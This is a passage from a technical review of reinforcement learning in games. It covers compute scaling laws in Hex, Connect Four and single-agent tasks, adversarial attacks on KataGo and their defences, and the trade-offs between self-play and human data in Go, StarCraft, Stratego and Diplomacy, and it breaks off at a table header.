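The Atari tests compare agents at one or two budgets. To see how strength grows with computation, some researchers train the same kind of agent many times, with budgets that differ by factors of thousands, and fit a curve called a *scaling law* to the results. Most of this work uses small board games, because agents learn them in hours and researchers can compare the agents with programs that play perfectly.

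### Hex on seven sizes of board

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect their own two sides. Enlarging the board makes the game harder without changing the rules. Jones trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, using networks that ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved a total of 2,800 copies at intervals during the training runs and rated them by having each pair play 1,024 games. Training took about 500 GPU-hours and the matches took about 100.

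The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. Jones set its rating to zero, so an agent's rating shows how far it falls short of perfect play.

For each board size, Jones then took the best rating that any agent had reached with a given amount of training compute. This *compute frontier* starts flat, at the level of random play. It then rises in a straight line, if the compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and flattens again at perfect play. On the rising part, the fitted formula is

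Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

where C is the number of operations used in training and n is the width of the board. Ten times as much compute adds 510 points. One more row and column costs 430 points, which takes about seven times as much compute to win back. On the 9 by 9 board, the formula reaches perfect play at about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, and the fastest agent needed a little under three hours on one consumer GPU.

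Jones also fitted the curve to results from the smaller boards alone and used it to predict results on the larger ones. The prediction error shrank exponentially with each small board added to the fit. Within Hex, researchers can therefore use experiments that need little compute to predict the results of experiments that need much more.

Jones's rule of thumb is that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of its games, though the fitted slope gives 71 per cent. The two-thirds figure also holds in a toy game where each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. Jones suggests that Hex players may in effect be drawing from pools of strategies, but says the resemblance may be a coincidence.

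### Paying in training or paying at the board

An agent can also gain strength by searching longer when it plays. Jones took agents trained on the 9 by 9 board and varied their search from 1 to 512 positions a move. At a fixed rating, each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the test-time compute needed by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position.

Suppose a program trained with 10¹⁵ operations needs 10⁹ operations a move to reach a certain rating, roughly a 64-position search with the largest of these networks. A program trained with 10¹⁶ operations would reach the same rating with about 6.7 × 10⁷ operations a move. The extra training takes 9 × 10¹⁵ operations and saves about 9.3 × 10⁸ on each move, so the savings equal the extra training after about 9.6 million moves, or about 240,000 games at 40 moves a game. Searching longer therefore uses much less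 compute for a single match, but a website that plays millions of games would use less overall by training for longer.

The exchange rate between training and test-time compute surprised Jones, who had thought test-time compute was much cheaper. The paper's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve play in every position that may come up.

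The Hex rate does not hold for every game. In Stratego, Ataraxos gained about 120 Elo points by searching about 300 times as long per move. At the Hex rate, it would have gained more than 1,000, though the two figures measure different things because Ataraxos uses a different kind of search.

### Connect Four, Pentago and the size of the network

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five marbles, and each turn ends with a quarter-turn of one quadrant of the board. Neumann and Gros trained every agent with six different random starts, producing pools of 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

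They express the result as a power law. If Elo rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then the chance that agent i beats agent j is

1 / (1 + (Cⱼ/Cᵢ)^α)

where the exponent α is the number of Elo points gained per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400.

| Game | Elo per tenfold compute | Exponent α | Wins with twice the compute | Wins with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
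| Hex | 510 | 1.3 | 71% | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |

Connect Four and Pentago have the same exponent, although Connect Four has at most 7 moves in a position and Pentago has up to 288. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex is so different. One possible reason is that Jones made networks wider and deeper, while they only made theirs wider.

With unlimited training, playing strength grew as the number of weights to the power of 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. Dividing the compute exponent by the size exponent implies that the best network's number of weights should grow as compute to the power of about 0.63. With ten times the compute, the best network would be about 4.2 times as large and trained on about 2.4 times as many positions.

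Larger networks were also more sample-efficient, always playing better than smaller ones after training on the same number of positions. But they needed more positions to reach their most compute-efficient point, so a project that minimises compute still plays more games as its budget grows.

For a fixed amount of training compute, the best agent stopped training well before its strength levelled off. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero trained into a long period of small gains, which Neumann and Gros take as a sign that their networks were too small. If the rule for Connect Four and Pentago also held for Go, chess and shogi, networks up to 100 times as large would have played better for the same training compute. They add that a smaller network takes less compute to run, which matters when a program has limited time to move.

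The factor of 100 is doubtful because it is based on the number of weights. The Connect Four and Pentago networks use each weight once per evaluation, while AlphaGo Zero's convolutional layers use each weight 361 times and so need as much computation as fully connected layers with 361 times as many weights. Hilton and colleagues found that their results for different kinds of network agreed much better when they measured size in operations per evaluation. The shortfall disappears when size is measured this way.

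### Common positions first

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, tried to explain these power laws by how often each position occurs. The empty Connect Four board occurs in every game. If the players move at random, each of the 7 positions after one move occurs in a seventh of games, and each of the 49 after two moves in about a forty-ninth. A position's frequency is therefore roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank from most to least common, a pattern known in word counts as Zipf's law. The agents' games followed it too, with the rank raised to a power between 0.8 and 1.0.

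One theory of language models holds that a network learns tasks in order of frequency, starting with the most common, and that a larger network learns more of them. The Connect Four agents partly fit this theory. Their value predictions were more accurate in common positions than in rare ones, and larger networks had smaller errors. The greater accuracy in common positions is surprising at first, because these positions come early in the game and a solver takes far longer to solve them than the rare, late ones.

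To test whether frequency affects the scaling law, Neumann and Gros varied how randomly the trained agents chose moves, which changes how often each position occurs. The size exponent changed along with the frequency exponent, even within a range where the randomness did not make the agents less likely to choose the best moves. The link is real but so far only qualitative. The relation was curved, whereas the theory predicts a straight line. The theory's formula also subtracts 1 from the frequency exponent, which would leave zero for the exponents measured in training.

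In checkers and the African game Oware, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Pieces leave the board in both games, so many different games end in the same few positions, which become common as a result. During training, the largest Oware network learned the openings and then partly forgot them, while it kept improving on endings that a crude search could have solved. Go games end with the board full of stones and don't converge in this way, so Go programs may avoid the problem.

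### Intrinsic performance

Elo requires an opponent, so in a single-player game researchers have only the score, which can rise unevenly as the agent improves. In StarPilot, a shooting game, the agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues note that an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. A curve of score against compute therefore bends wherever the scoring rules make points easier or harder to get.

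"Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning" defines an agent's *intrinsic performance* as the least compute needed to reach its score by any network in a family of different sizes, all trained in the same way. Suppose a small network needs 6 units of compute to reach 15 points, a medium one needs 3 and a large one needs 5. Every agent that scores 15 then has an intrinsic performance of 3, however much compute its own training used. Replacing score with intrinsic performance removes the bends in the curve of performance against compute, because the best agent at each compute budget has an intrinsic performance equal to that budget.

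What remains to be measured is how agents away from the frontier behave. Across shooting and platform games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and a simple image task, Hilton and colleagues found that

I^(−β) = (N꜀/N)^a + (E꜀/E)^b

I is intrinsic performance, N the number of weights and E the number of environment steps. The other symbols are constants fitted to each game. The first term on the right is the handicap from a small network, and the second is the handicap from little experience. Reducing one does not remove the other. In StarPilot, the formula predicts that an infinitely wide network would reach the largest network's final score in about half as many steps, so widening the network further could save at most about half of the steps.

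The formula also gives the best way to divide a larger budget. The best network size grows as compute raised to the exponent in the table.

| Task | Exponent | Network size for 10 times the budget | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, hard version | 0.54 | × 3.5 | × 2.9 |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.63 | × 4.2 | × 2.4 |
| Dota 2, one against one | 0.76 | × 5.8 | × 1.7 |

Hilton and colleagues warn against relying on the exact exponents. They took all budgets for a given network from a single training run, although the best learning rate depends on when the run will stop. They suspect that careful measurements might give about 0.5 everywhere, as in language modelling.

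*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a way to get Elo ratings for single-player tasks. The researchers treated two agents' results over a whole evaluation set as a match between them, computed a win rate, and converted it to a rating, with random play at zero. They then fitted a straight line to the ratings against the logarithm of compute, as Jones had done for Hex.

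### Slow simulators and long horizons

The calculations so far ignore the compute used to run the game. A slow simulator adds compute to every step, so it is more efficient to use a larger network and learn more from fewer steps. The constants fitted to the hard version of StarPilot imply that, if the simulator uses no compute, a network of 20,000 weights trained for 7.9 million steps reaches one fairly low score with the least compute. If each step of the game takes as much compute as running a network of 100,000 weights, the most efficient choice is a network of about 65,000 weights trained for 3.7 million steps. Keeping the small network would then take about 50% more compute.

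The effect shrinks when the network already uses much more compute than the simulator. Hilton and colleagues conclude that training a network from scratch is usually wasteful if it uses much less compute than its simulator. The simulator's compute therefore hardly matters for board games, but it may be the most important factor for a commercial video game such as EA's football game.

The same researchers tested the effect of a longer *horizon*, the number of steps over which the learner spreads credit for a reward. Their agent classified handwritten digits and was rewarded immediately, so any horizon longer than one step only added noise from the rewards for other digits. In theory, the variance of the update should be a fixed part plus a part proportional to h + 1/h − 2, where h is the horizon. This expression is 0 when h is 1 and about 254 when h is 256. An update with twice the variance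 needs twice as many samples to be equally reliable.

The number of steps needed to get 99 per cent of digits right grew roughly linearly with the horizon, except at the shortest horizons, where it sometimes fell as the horizon grew. At long horizons, doubling the horizon nearly doubles the experience required, while the exponent for the best network size should stay the same. This may partly explain why a network of a given size has to train about 2,000 times as long on Dota 2 as on the digits before it is the efficient choice. But the digits are independent of one another, so the experiment leaves out exploration and long plans, which make a delayed reward much harder to learn from in a real game.

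### Does search during training earn its cost?

AlphaZero-style programs use nearly all of their training compute for search. Boige and colleagues tested whether a program could do without search by comparing AlphaZero's method with approximate value iteration (AVI), a much older method.

An AVI program has a value network and no policy network. At each turn, it estimates the value to the opponent of the position after each legal move, and reverses the sign. If three moves lead to positions worth +0.2, −0.5 and +0.1 to the opponent, they are worth −0.2, +0.5 and −0.1 to the program. The highest of these, +0.5, becomes the training target for the current position. The program plays that move, except that 30 per cent of the time it plays a random one to explore.

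Theorists have long distrusted this combination because estimates that learn from one another can diverge, and random moves add to the risk. None of the 20 training runs on each of the two main games diverged. Boige and colleagues suggest that the change of sign at every turn helps, since an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the other player one move earlier. They did not test this explanation.

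AVI and AlphaZero had equal training data but differed in compute, measured here in forward-pass equivalents, with a training pass counted as three evaluations. Each position was used about four times in training. In Connect Four, AVI therefore used at most 19 units per position (7 for choosing the move and 12 for training), while AlphaZero, with 512 simulations a move, used 524. In Hex on a 7 by 7 board, AVI used at most 61 and AlphaZero 524. Training AVI took about two hours in Connect Four and 20 hours in Hex, compared with two days and four days for AlphaZero, though the runs used a mixture of machines.

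In matches scored from −1 (all losses) to +1 (all wins), AVI scored −0.09 against the strongest AlphaZero agent in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex (about 69 wins in 100). AVI's learned values were more accurate than AlphaZero's in both games when checked against perfect solvers. The fairest test of compute is Hex with AlphaZero limited to 32 simulations, where both methods took about 20 hours and AVI again made fewer errors.

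In the larger games, Othello and Go on a 9 by 9 board, AVI without search lost to MiniZero, a published AlphaZero-style program that searched 200 positions a move. But MiniZero became stronger in both games when the researchers replaced its values with AVI's in its search. They suggest that search may help more with choosing moves in play than with learning values. These matches don't settle how much search helps in training, because AVI and MiniZero trained separately, on unmatched budgets.

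AVI's compute advantage would also shrink on a full-sized Go board. To look one move ahead, AVI has to evaluate every legal move, which takes up to 361 evaluations. Search can ignore most legal moves, and KataGo's searches averaged a similar 225 to 400 simulations a move in training.

Long searches may be a poor use of a small training budget in full-sized Go. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes KLENT, a program that won every evaluation game on the 19 by 19 board against an AlphaZero agent trained with the same simulator budget. The AlphaZero agent used only 16 simulations a move in training, the strongest of the settings tried. KLENT's developers treat their Elo figures as supplementary because adding redundant or biased agents to a pool can shift its ratings.

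### Strength against the worst opponent

A rating measures average strength against a pool of opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) instead looked for the opponent KataGo would do worst against. They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, which was by then far stronger than in its first run. The new program had a small network and learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the positions where it was its own turn to move. During search, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

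The first adversary took 20 GPU-days to train. It got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo did not search. A simple rule against early passing stopped it completely. The second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

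An adversary trained to beat KataGo won 97 per cent of games against it at 4,096 simulations a move, a setting at which KataGo plays far above human level. More search helped KataGo only a little. With 10 million simulations a move, which take over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle. Based only on its games against KataGo, the adversary would be rated about 600 points above KataGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without computer help.

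KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from ring positions. The adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47 per cent of games against the defended version.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They tested later versions of KataGo that had trained on many more ring positions. They ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in case the weakness came from the network design. Their recount of KataGo's training compute lowers the original adversary's compute from 14 to 10 per cent of KataGo's.

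| Defence | Simulations a move | Adversary's compute as a share of the defender's | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (June 2022) | 4,096 | 10% | 97% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
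| Transformer network | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Each row has an adversary trained for that defender, except that two adversaries attacked the program from the nine rounds. The adversary that took 5 per cent of the compute won only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations. The share for the transformer is large because that program trained for only 563 GPU-days. Most of its adversary's compute went into training the original adversary, which the researchers only had to adapt.

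The defences made KataGo harder to attack. Between June 2022 and May 2024, KataGo's training compute nearly doubled, the adversary's total compute rose from 2,223 to 3,671 GPU-days, and the adversary's win rate at 4,096 simulations fell from 97 to 75 per cent. But no defence stopped a newly trained adversary, and most of the attacks that worked were new versions of the ring. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had seen but not rings in general, which a human beginner can learn to defend against from a short explanation.

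In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design is not the cause of the weaknesses, because the transformer was also defeated. They suspect self-play, in which the program only meets an opponent that shares its weaknesses. Training against many different opponents, as AlphaStar did, might help, but they did not test it. AlphaStar used three quarters of its hardware to produce such opponents, so a Go program without these weaknesses would probably need much more compute than the published runs.

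### From small games to Go, StarCraft and Stratego

The relationship between compute and playing strength probably has the same general shape in Go. KataGo's first run gained about 1,350 Elo points as its compute grew from 15 to 513 GPU-days, or about 880 points for each tenfold increase. This somewhat overstates the gain from training, because ratings at equal simulations favour larger networks. Still, the gain per tenfold increase was above the 510 points of Hex and four times the 220 of Connect Four, so a prediction based on either smaller game would have substantially underestimated Go's slope.

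The compute needed to reach a given level is even harder to predict, because small errors multiply. Extrapolated to a 19 by 19 board, the Hex formula gives 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations for perfect play, about 160 times the compute used for self-play in AlphaGo Zero's short run. If each extra row multiplied the compute by six instead of seven, the estimate would be nearly five times lower. Even this estimate only extrapolates within one game, from boards of at most nine rows.

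Perfect play is also known for the small games, so agents can reach it. Nobody knows how far the best Go programs are from perfect play. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that strength in games like Go may keep growing with compute for many orders of magnitude, while chess programs long ago became strong enough to beat any human. Further gains in strength may therefore matter only in matches between programs.

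The closest evidence for games with hidden information is the Dota 2 experiment by Hilton and colleagues, whose agents trained for 13.6 to 82.6 billion steps. Strength also roughly followed a power law in this experiment, but it deviated from the fitted line at the highest ratings. The researchers used a simplified one-on-one version of the game and trained each network size once.

In StarCraft, strategies can beat one another in a cycle, which a single rating hides. An agent could therefore improve smoothly against its training pool and still lose to a strategy outside it. For Stratego, DeepNash and Ataraxos give two data points rather than a curve. They differ about 500-fold in cost, and the cheaper program is probably stronger, so the choice of method mattered more there than anything a scaling law for one method could have predicted.

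## Training from scratch and training from expert play

When records of human play exist for a game, a team can train an agent on them or start from random play. The two best-known experiments comparing these approaches had opposite results. In Go, a network that learned only from its own games took less than a day to overtake one that learned from human games. In StarCraft II, an agent trained without human games ended up weaker than the easiest opponent built into the game.

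### A day's lead in Go

DeepMind trained one copy of AlphaGo Zero's network by self-play and another by imitation from games on KGS, an online Go server, with the winner as the value target. For the second copy, Silver and colleagues gave the value target a hundredth of its usual weight, because earlier networks that learned from human games had overfitted it. All the positions in a game share one result, so a large network can memorise the game instead of learning to evaluate positions.

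The network trained on expert games was stronger at first. After 72 hours it predicted 60.4 per cent of the moves in held-out KGS games, a record at the time, and it also predicted the winners of professional games better than the self-play network did. But the self-play network beat it within the first 24 hours of training, after roughly 1.6 million games if self-play ran at an even rate.

Human beginners learn ladders in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only much later in training. It found several of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer variations they had not known. Silver and colleagues suggest that its strategy may be fundamentally different from human play, which would explain how it could predict human moves less well and still win.

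This experiment compared self-play with imitation alone. AlphaGo Master, which shared AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and search, is a closer test of training on human games followed by self-play. It also used hand-made input features and AlphaGo Lee's rollouts, which are quick games played to the end to help judge a position. It was rated 4,858, compared with 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero.

That result shows that a Go program can reach the top level of play without human games. It is weaker evidence that human games hold a program back, because the two programs differed in their starting weights, features and rollouts. They may also have differed in training time, which DeepMind did not publish for Master. Any of these differences could explain the 327-point gap.

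### What each use of human games added in StarCraft

Vinyals and colleagues ran a finer-grained experiment on AlphaStar in the same reduced set-up as their league tests, with one map, one match-up (Protoss against Protoss) and 10¹⁰ environment steps per run, about a tenth of what each agent used in the full league. The ratings below come from the published figure, and each of the last two rows adds one ingredient to the row above it.

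| Use of human games | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitated weights | 1,020 |
| Plus a penalty for drifting from the imitated policy | 1,400 |
| Plus rewards for following recorded strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, the game's own Very Easy bot 418 and its Elite bot 603.

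Imitation used experience far more efficiently than self-play did. The self-taught agent scored 149 after 10¹⁰ steps, which is about 117 years of play at roughly 0.37 seconds a step. The imitating agent scored 936 after training on human records of about 18 years of play.

The robotics researcher Irpan writes in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* that he had not expected imitation to work at all in a game as long as StarCraft. A small mistake takes the agent to a position that the experts visited less often, where its next mistake is likely to be larger. If the error rate is ε per step, the worst-case total error over T steps grows as T²ε. With an error rate of one in 10,000, this total is 4 over 200 steps and 400 over 2,000. A ten-minute StarCraft game has about 1,600 steps for AlphaStar, while a Go player makes about 100 moves per game. Irpan guesses that a large collection of games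 by players of varying skill contains many recoveries from mistakes, which the agent can also learn.

Reinforcement learning from the imitated weights added only 84 points. Imitating humans gives the agent a wide repertoire, but self-play can quickly erase skills it has not yet mastered, such as using aircraft. The penalty for diverging from the imitated policy counters this, and added 380 points. It is the sum of each imitated probability times the logarithm of its ratio to the agent's probability. If the imitated policy builds aircraft 5 per cent of the time, the penalty is 0.15 when the agent builds them one time in 1,000 and 0.38 when it builds them one time in 100,000. Because the penalty keeps growing as the agent abandons a human option, the agent still tries that option occasionally and can return to it once its skills have improved.

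The same pressure keeps the agent close to mistaken human habits, but it had one welcome effect. Although AlphaStar's interface let it select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, the agent seldom exploited this, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to the human data.

The last technique uses recorded human strategies as goals. The system picks a human game at random and extracts the first 20 buildings and units in order, along with a list of everything the player built. The main agent earns extra reward for matching them. The system scores the opening by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one build order into the other. Each type of reward is active only a quarter of the time, so the agent has room to depart from the recording. This leads the agent to try openings it would not have chosen, but the designers had to know which facts about a game describe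 a StarCraft strategy.

The test favours agents trained on human data because the opponents that set the ratings included early members of the full league, whose training had started from human games. An agent with strong but unfamiliar strategies might score lower than it should against them. However, this bias can't explain much of a rating below that of the Very Easy bot.

### StarCraft on a smaller budget

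In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar with 288 V100 GPUs for 33 days, about 9,500 GPU-days. At the speeds they report, their agents collected about 13 billion new steps, roughly 1 per cent of what AlphaStar's league collected. They trained for one race, Zerg, on one map, and cut the network from 139 million weights to 20 million.

The researchers first trained an agent to imitate 309,571 human games. Trained on the unmodified records, it won 68 per cent of its games against the Elite bot. Because most recorded steps are routine, the researchers then trained less often on steps where the player did nothing and more often on rare commands, which raised the win rate to 85 per cent.

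Tencent's researchers next copied AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale and ran it for five days. The agents settled on the same few ground units and gradually stopped using the race's other units. AlphaStar's exploiters were reset to the weights learned by imitation every day or two and still caught up with the main agents. The same cycle would have taken more than ten days on Tencent's hardware, and shorter cycles produced exploiters too weak to improve the main agent.

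Han and colleagues responded partly by adding more human knowledge. They trained six extra imitation networks, each on games that featured a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from these networks. They also wrote rules for a few critical decisions. One rule applies when the agent sees signs that the enemy will build flying units called Mutalisks. The right reply is to upgrade its main building so that it can later produce a counter. A player makes that decision about once in thousands of steps, so an agent exploring at random almost never learns to connect it to the result. The rule adds a term to the loss in those positions only, pulling the agent's probabilities towards the expert's choice. The team could remove the rules once the agent had explored these decisions.

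After eight days, the agent won every game against a diamond-ranked player. Later versions won nine of ten games against two players from master, the league just below Grandmaster. These are few games, and the agent did not have the camera limits of the final AlphaStar, but its opponents played it several times in a row and could adapt.

In the same study, the agent drifted away from human openings as it trained, although it earned rewards for following them. When the team kept those rewards on all the time for two days, the drift stopped, but the agent improved much more slowly.

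### Why Go and StarCraft disagree

In Go, search finds better moves than the network alone from early in training, and even games between random players have a winner to learn from. AlphaStar did not use search, and winning at StarCraft takes a working economy and an army, which two random players would probably almost never build. Learning StarCraft from random play is therefore close to the combination lock problem, where random actions rarely reach the reward.

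That explanation combines two causes, the lack of search and the length of the plans. Other games help to separate them.

| Game and agent | Lookahead in training | Expert input to training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | tree search | none | beat all earlier versions |
| Stratego, DeepNash | none | none | human expert level |
| Two-player Diplomacy, DORA | one turn | none | superhuman |
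| Dota 2, OpenAI Five | none | hand-made rewards, some scripts | beat the world champions |
| StarCraft, AlphaStar without human games | none | none | below the Very Easy bot after 10¹⁰ steps |

An agent without search does not always need human games. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how DeepNash reached its level by self-play from scratch, without search or an explicit model of its opponent. Ataraxos later played better, also without human games. Stratego lacks StarCraft's long chain of preparation. Players move one piece per turn, and even aimless moves lead to fights that reveal and remove pieces, so a poor player probably still gets results it can learn from.

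Training from scratch can also work when there are very many possible actions. Diplomacy is a board game in which players order armies and fleets around a map of Europe, all at the same time, and a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible sets of orders in a turn. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained DORA without human games or hand-made rewards for a version with only two players, France and Austria. In one position in the paper, exactly two of Austria's possible sets of orders would dislodge a key French unit, and random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA instead takes orders that already look good, changes those of a few neighbouring units, and checks the changed versions by using the rules to look one turn ahead. Small changes to a good plan are much more likely to be good than random plans, so DORA could find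 good orders without human examples.

Learning StarCraft without human games might also require only a larger training budget. The Generals.io agent, which also learned from scratch, took 260 billion steps, 26 times as many as AlphaStar's test runs. The self-taught StarCraft agent was far behind after 10¹⁰ steps, with a rating of 149, but no experiment shows how well it would have played after a trillion.

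### Starting from recorded positions

*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test of the explanation, which keeps a game's strategy fixed and changes only how hard it is to find by chance. The paper studies another use of expert records, in which the agent starts from a position in the middle of a recorded game and plays on from there instead of copying the recorded moves. KataGo's developers had used the same method to teach it about ring positions. Because the method needs only positions, it can use records that are too few or too incomplete for imitation, but the simulator has to be able to load any position, including its hidden information.

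Lanier and colleagues lengthened every decision in two small card games, Kuhn poker and a four-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. To make a choice, the agent must walk across a grid to the matching square in exactly as many steps as the distance requires, or it forfeits. If it can move in four directions, at most two of them bring it closer, so an agent moving at random has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a square 10 steps away and at most a one in a million chance of reaching one 20 steps away.

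Each agent trained for 16 million steps and was scored by its *exploitability*, the average amount that the best possible opponent could gain against it, which is zero for perfect play. When agents did not have to walk, ordinary self-play did as well as any other method. In Goofspiel, it stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6 with a walking distance of 10. With a distance of 20, it stayed at about 6, which means it had learned nothing useful. Agents that started from recorded positions kept improving at both distances.

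The recorded games came from a script that walked perfectly but chose its cards at random. They therefore contained no card strategy, and the whole gain came from putting the agent in situations where its choices mattered. This supports the exploration explanation for StarCraft more directly than comparisons between games can, though on a far smaller scale. Simple imitation might have worked as well in these games.

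Training from recorded positions can also give an agent false beliefs about hidden information. Suppose player 1 secretly chooses left or right and player 2 has to guess. The best guess depends on player 1's strategy. If training starts after the choice, from records in which left and right are equally common, player 2 learns to treat them as equally likely whatever player 1's strategy is. In a game designed to expose this problem, agents trained only from recorded positions ended with an exploitability above 0.7, while agents trained by ordinary self-play ended close to zero.

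The remedy is to start half of the games at the beginning and add an input that indicates whether a game started there or from a recorded position. In real play the input always indicates a normal start, so the network can use what it learned from recorded positions without carrying over the wrong odds. In the version of the game with a distance of 20, this kept most of the gain in exploration and greatly reduced the bias.

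### Hints inside the search

Expert knowledge can also enter as a rule in the tree search. The usual test compares a program with the rule to one without it, so it cannot show whether the network learned anything or the rule only corrected its moves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *When Search Teaches Style* by switching the rule's hints on and off independently in training and in play.

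The experiments used an AlphaZero-style program for Go and Gomoku, a game of five in a row, on a 9 by 9 board. A hand-written module finds urgent moves, such as blocking a line of four or rescuing stones about to be captured, and acts only on the first move of each search. The soft version of the module raises the probability of urgent moves. In Go, for example, it multiplies the weight of the only available capture by about 55, so a move to which the network gives a probability of 0.3 per cent enters the search at about 14 per cent. The hard version deletes all other moves when an urgent one exists. The network never receives these hints as input, so it can learn from them only through the search probabilities and the positions its games reach.

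All versions had the same training budget within each game. The table gives the share of forced-defence positions in which the program found a correct move.

| Hints in training | Gomoku, hints off in play | Go, hints off in play | Gomoku, hard hints in play | Go, hard hints in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 0.6% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Soft | 26.5% | 31.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Hard | 26.3% | 33.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

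The network kept some of what it learned from the hints but lost most of its skill when they were removed. It learned about as much from hints that raised the probability of good moves as from hard hints, which deleted the other moves. In Go, a program with hard hints in both training and play beat one with no hints by 99 percentage points, but the lead fell to 33 points when the hints were turned off during play.

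The network trained with hard hints also did poorly on unfamiliar positions. In one set of Gomoku tests with the hints off, it found 17.3 per cent of defences on familiar kinds of shape, while the unguided network found none. On unfamiliar shapes, it found 67 of 1,500 defences, compared with 48 for the unguided network. With the hints on, both networks found 1,461 of the 1,500, so the positions were solvable and the hint-trained network had mostly learned particular patterns.

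These programs were weak. The Go networks trained on only about 1,300 games each, and Li and colleagues tested forced defences instead of whole games. A stronger network might learn more. KataGo avoids the problem by using ladder inputs, which stay available when it plays.

### When the other players are people

In the games discussed so far, learning from human data is faster but has the drawback of biasing the agent towards human play. In a cooperative game, that bias can be the reason to use human data.

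In full Diplomacy, seven players each start with a few of the 34 supply centres and try to control 18, which is almost impossible without other players' help. In the *no-press* version the players cannot talk, so they cooperate only through their moves, for instance by ordering a unit to support another player's attack. In a draw, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all the players' squared counts, so seven equally skilled players would average 14.3 per cent.

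In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play that converges is guaranteed to produce a policy that does not lose on average in a balanced game, whoever the opponent is. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) explains that cooperation removes this guarantee, even with "infinite compute and memory". A group of agents can settle on any of many workable conventions, and people use only a few of them. The paper compares this with an agent that learns to communicate by talking to copies of itself, which would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

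Experiments with DORA had already shown that which agent does better can depend on the other players. An agent trained on human games did extremely badly when it played with six copies of DORA, and DORA did badly when one copy played with six human-trained agents.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained a new agent, Diplodocus, which measures each choice by

expected score − λ × KL(π, τ)

τ is a policy that imitates people, π is the agent's own policy, and KL is again the distance between them. The agent chooses an action with probability roughly proportional to τ × exp(Q/λ), where Q is the action's expected score. Suppose people choose one order 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, and the rarer order has an expected score 0.02 higher. The agent then plays the rarer order 12 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1, 45 per cent with λ = 0.01, and practically 100 per cent with λ = 0.0001.

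During self-play, Diplodocus draws each player's λ at random from a few values, so some players mostly imitate humans and others mainly play to win. In real games, it models the other players as the same kind of mixture but uses a very small λ for itself. It therefore predicts that the others will follow human conventions and plays nearly the best reply to them.

The table shows scores against a varied pool of other programs and in a tournament with 62 people. Each of the 200 tournament games had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. The ranks are among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

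| Agent | Use of human games | Score against programs | Score against people | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
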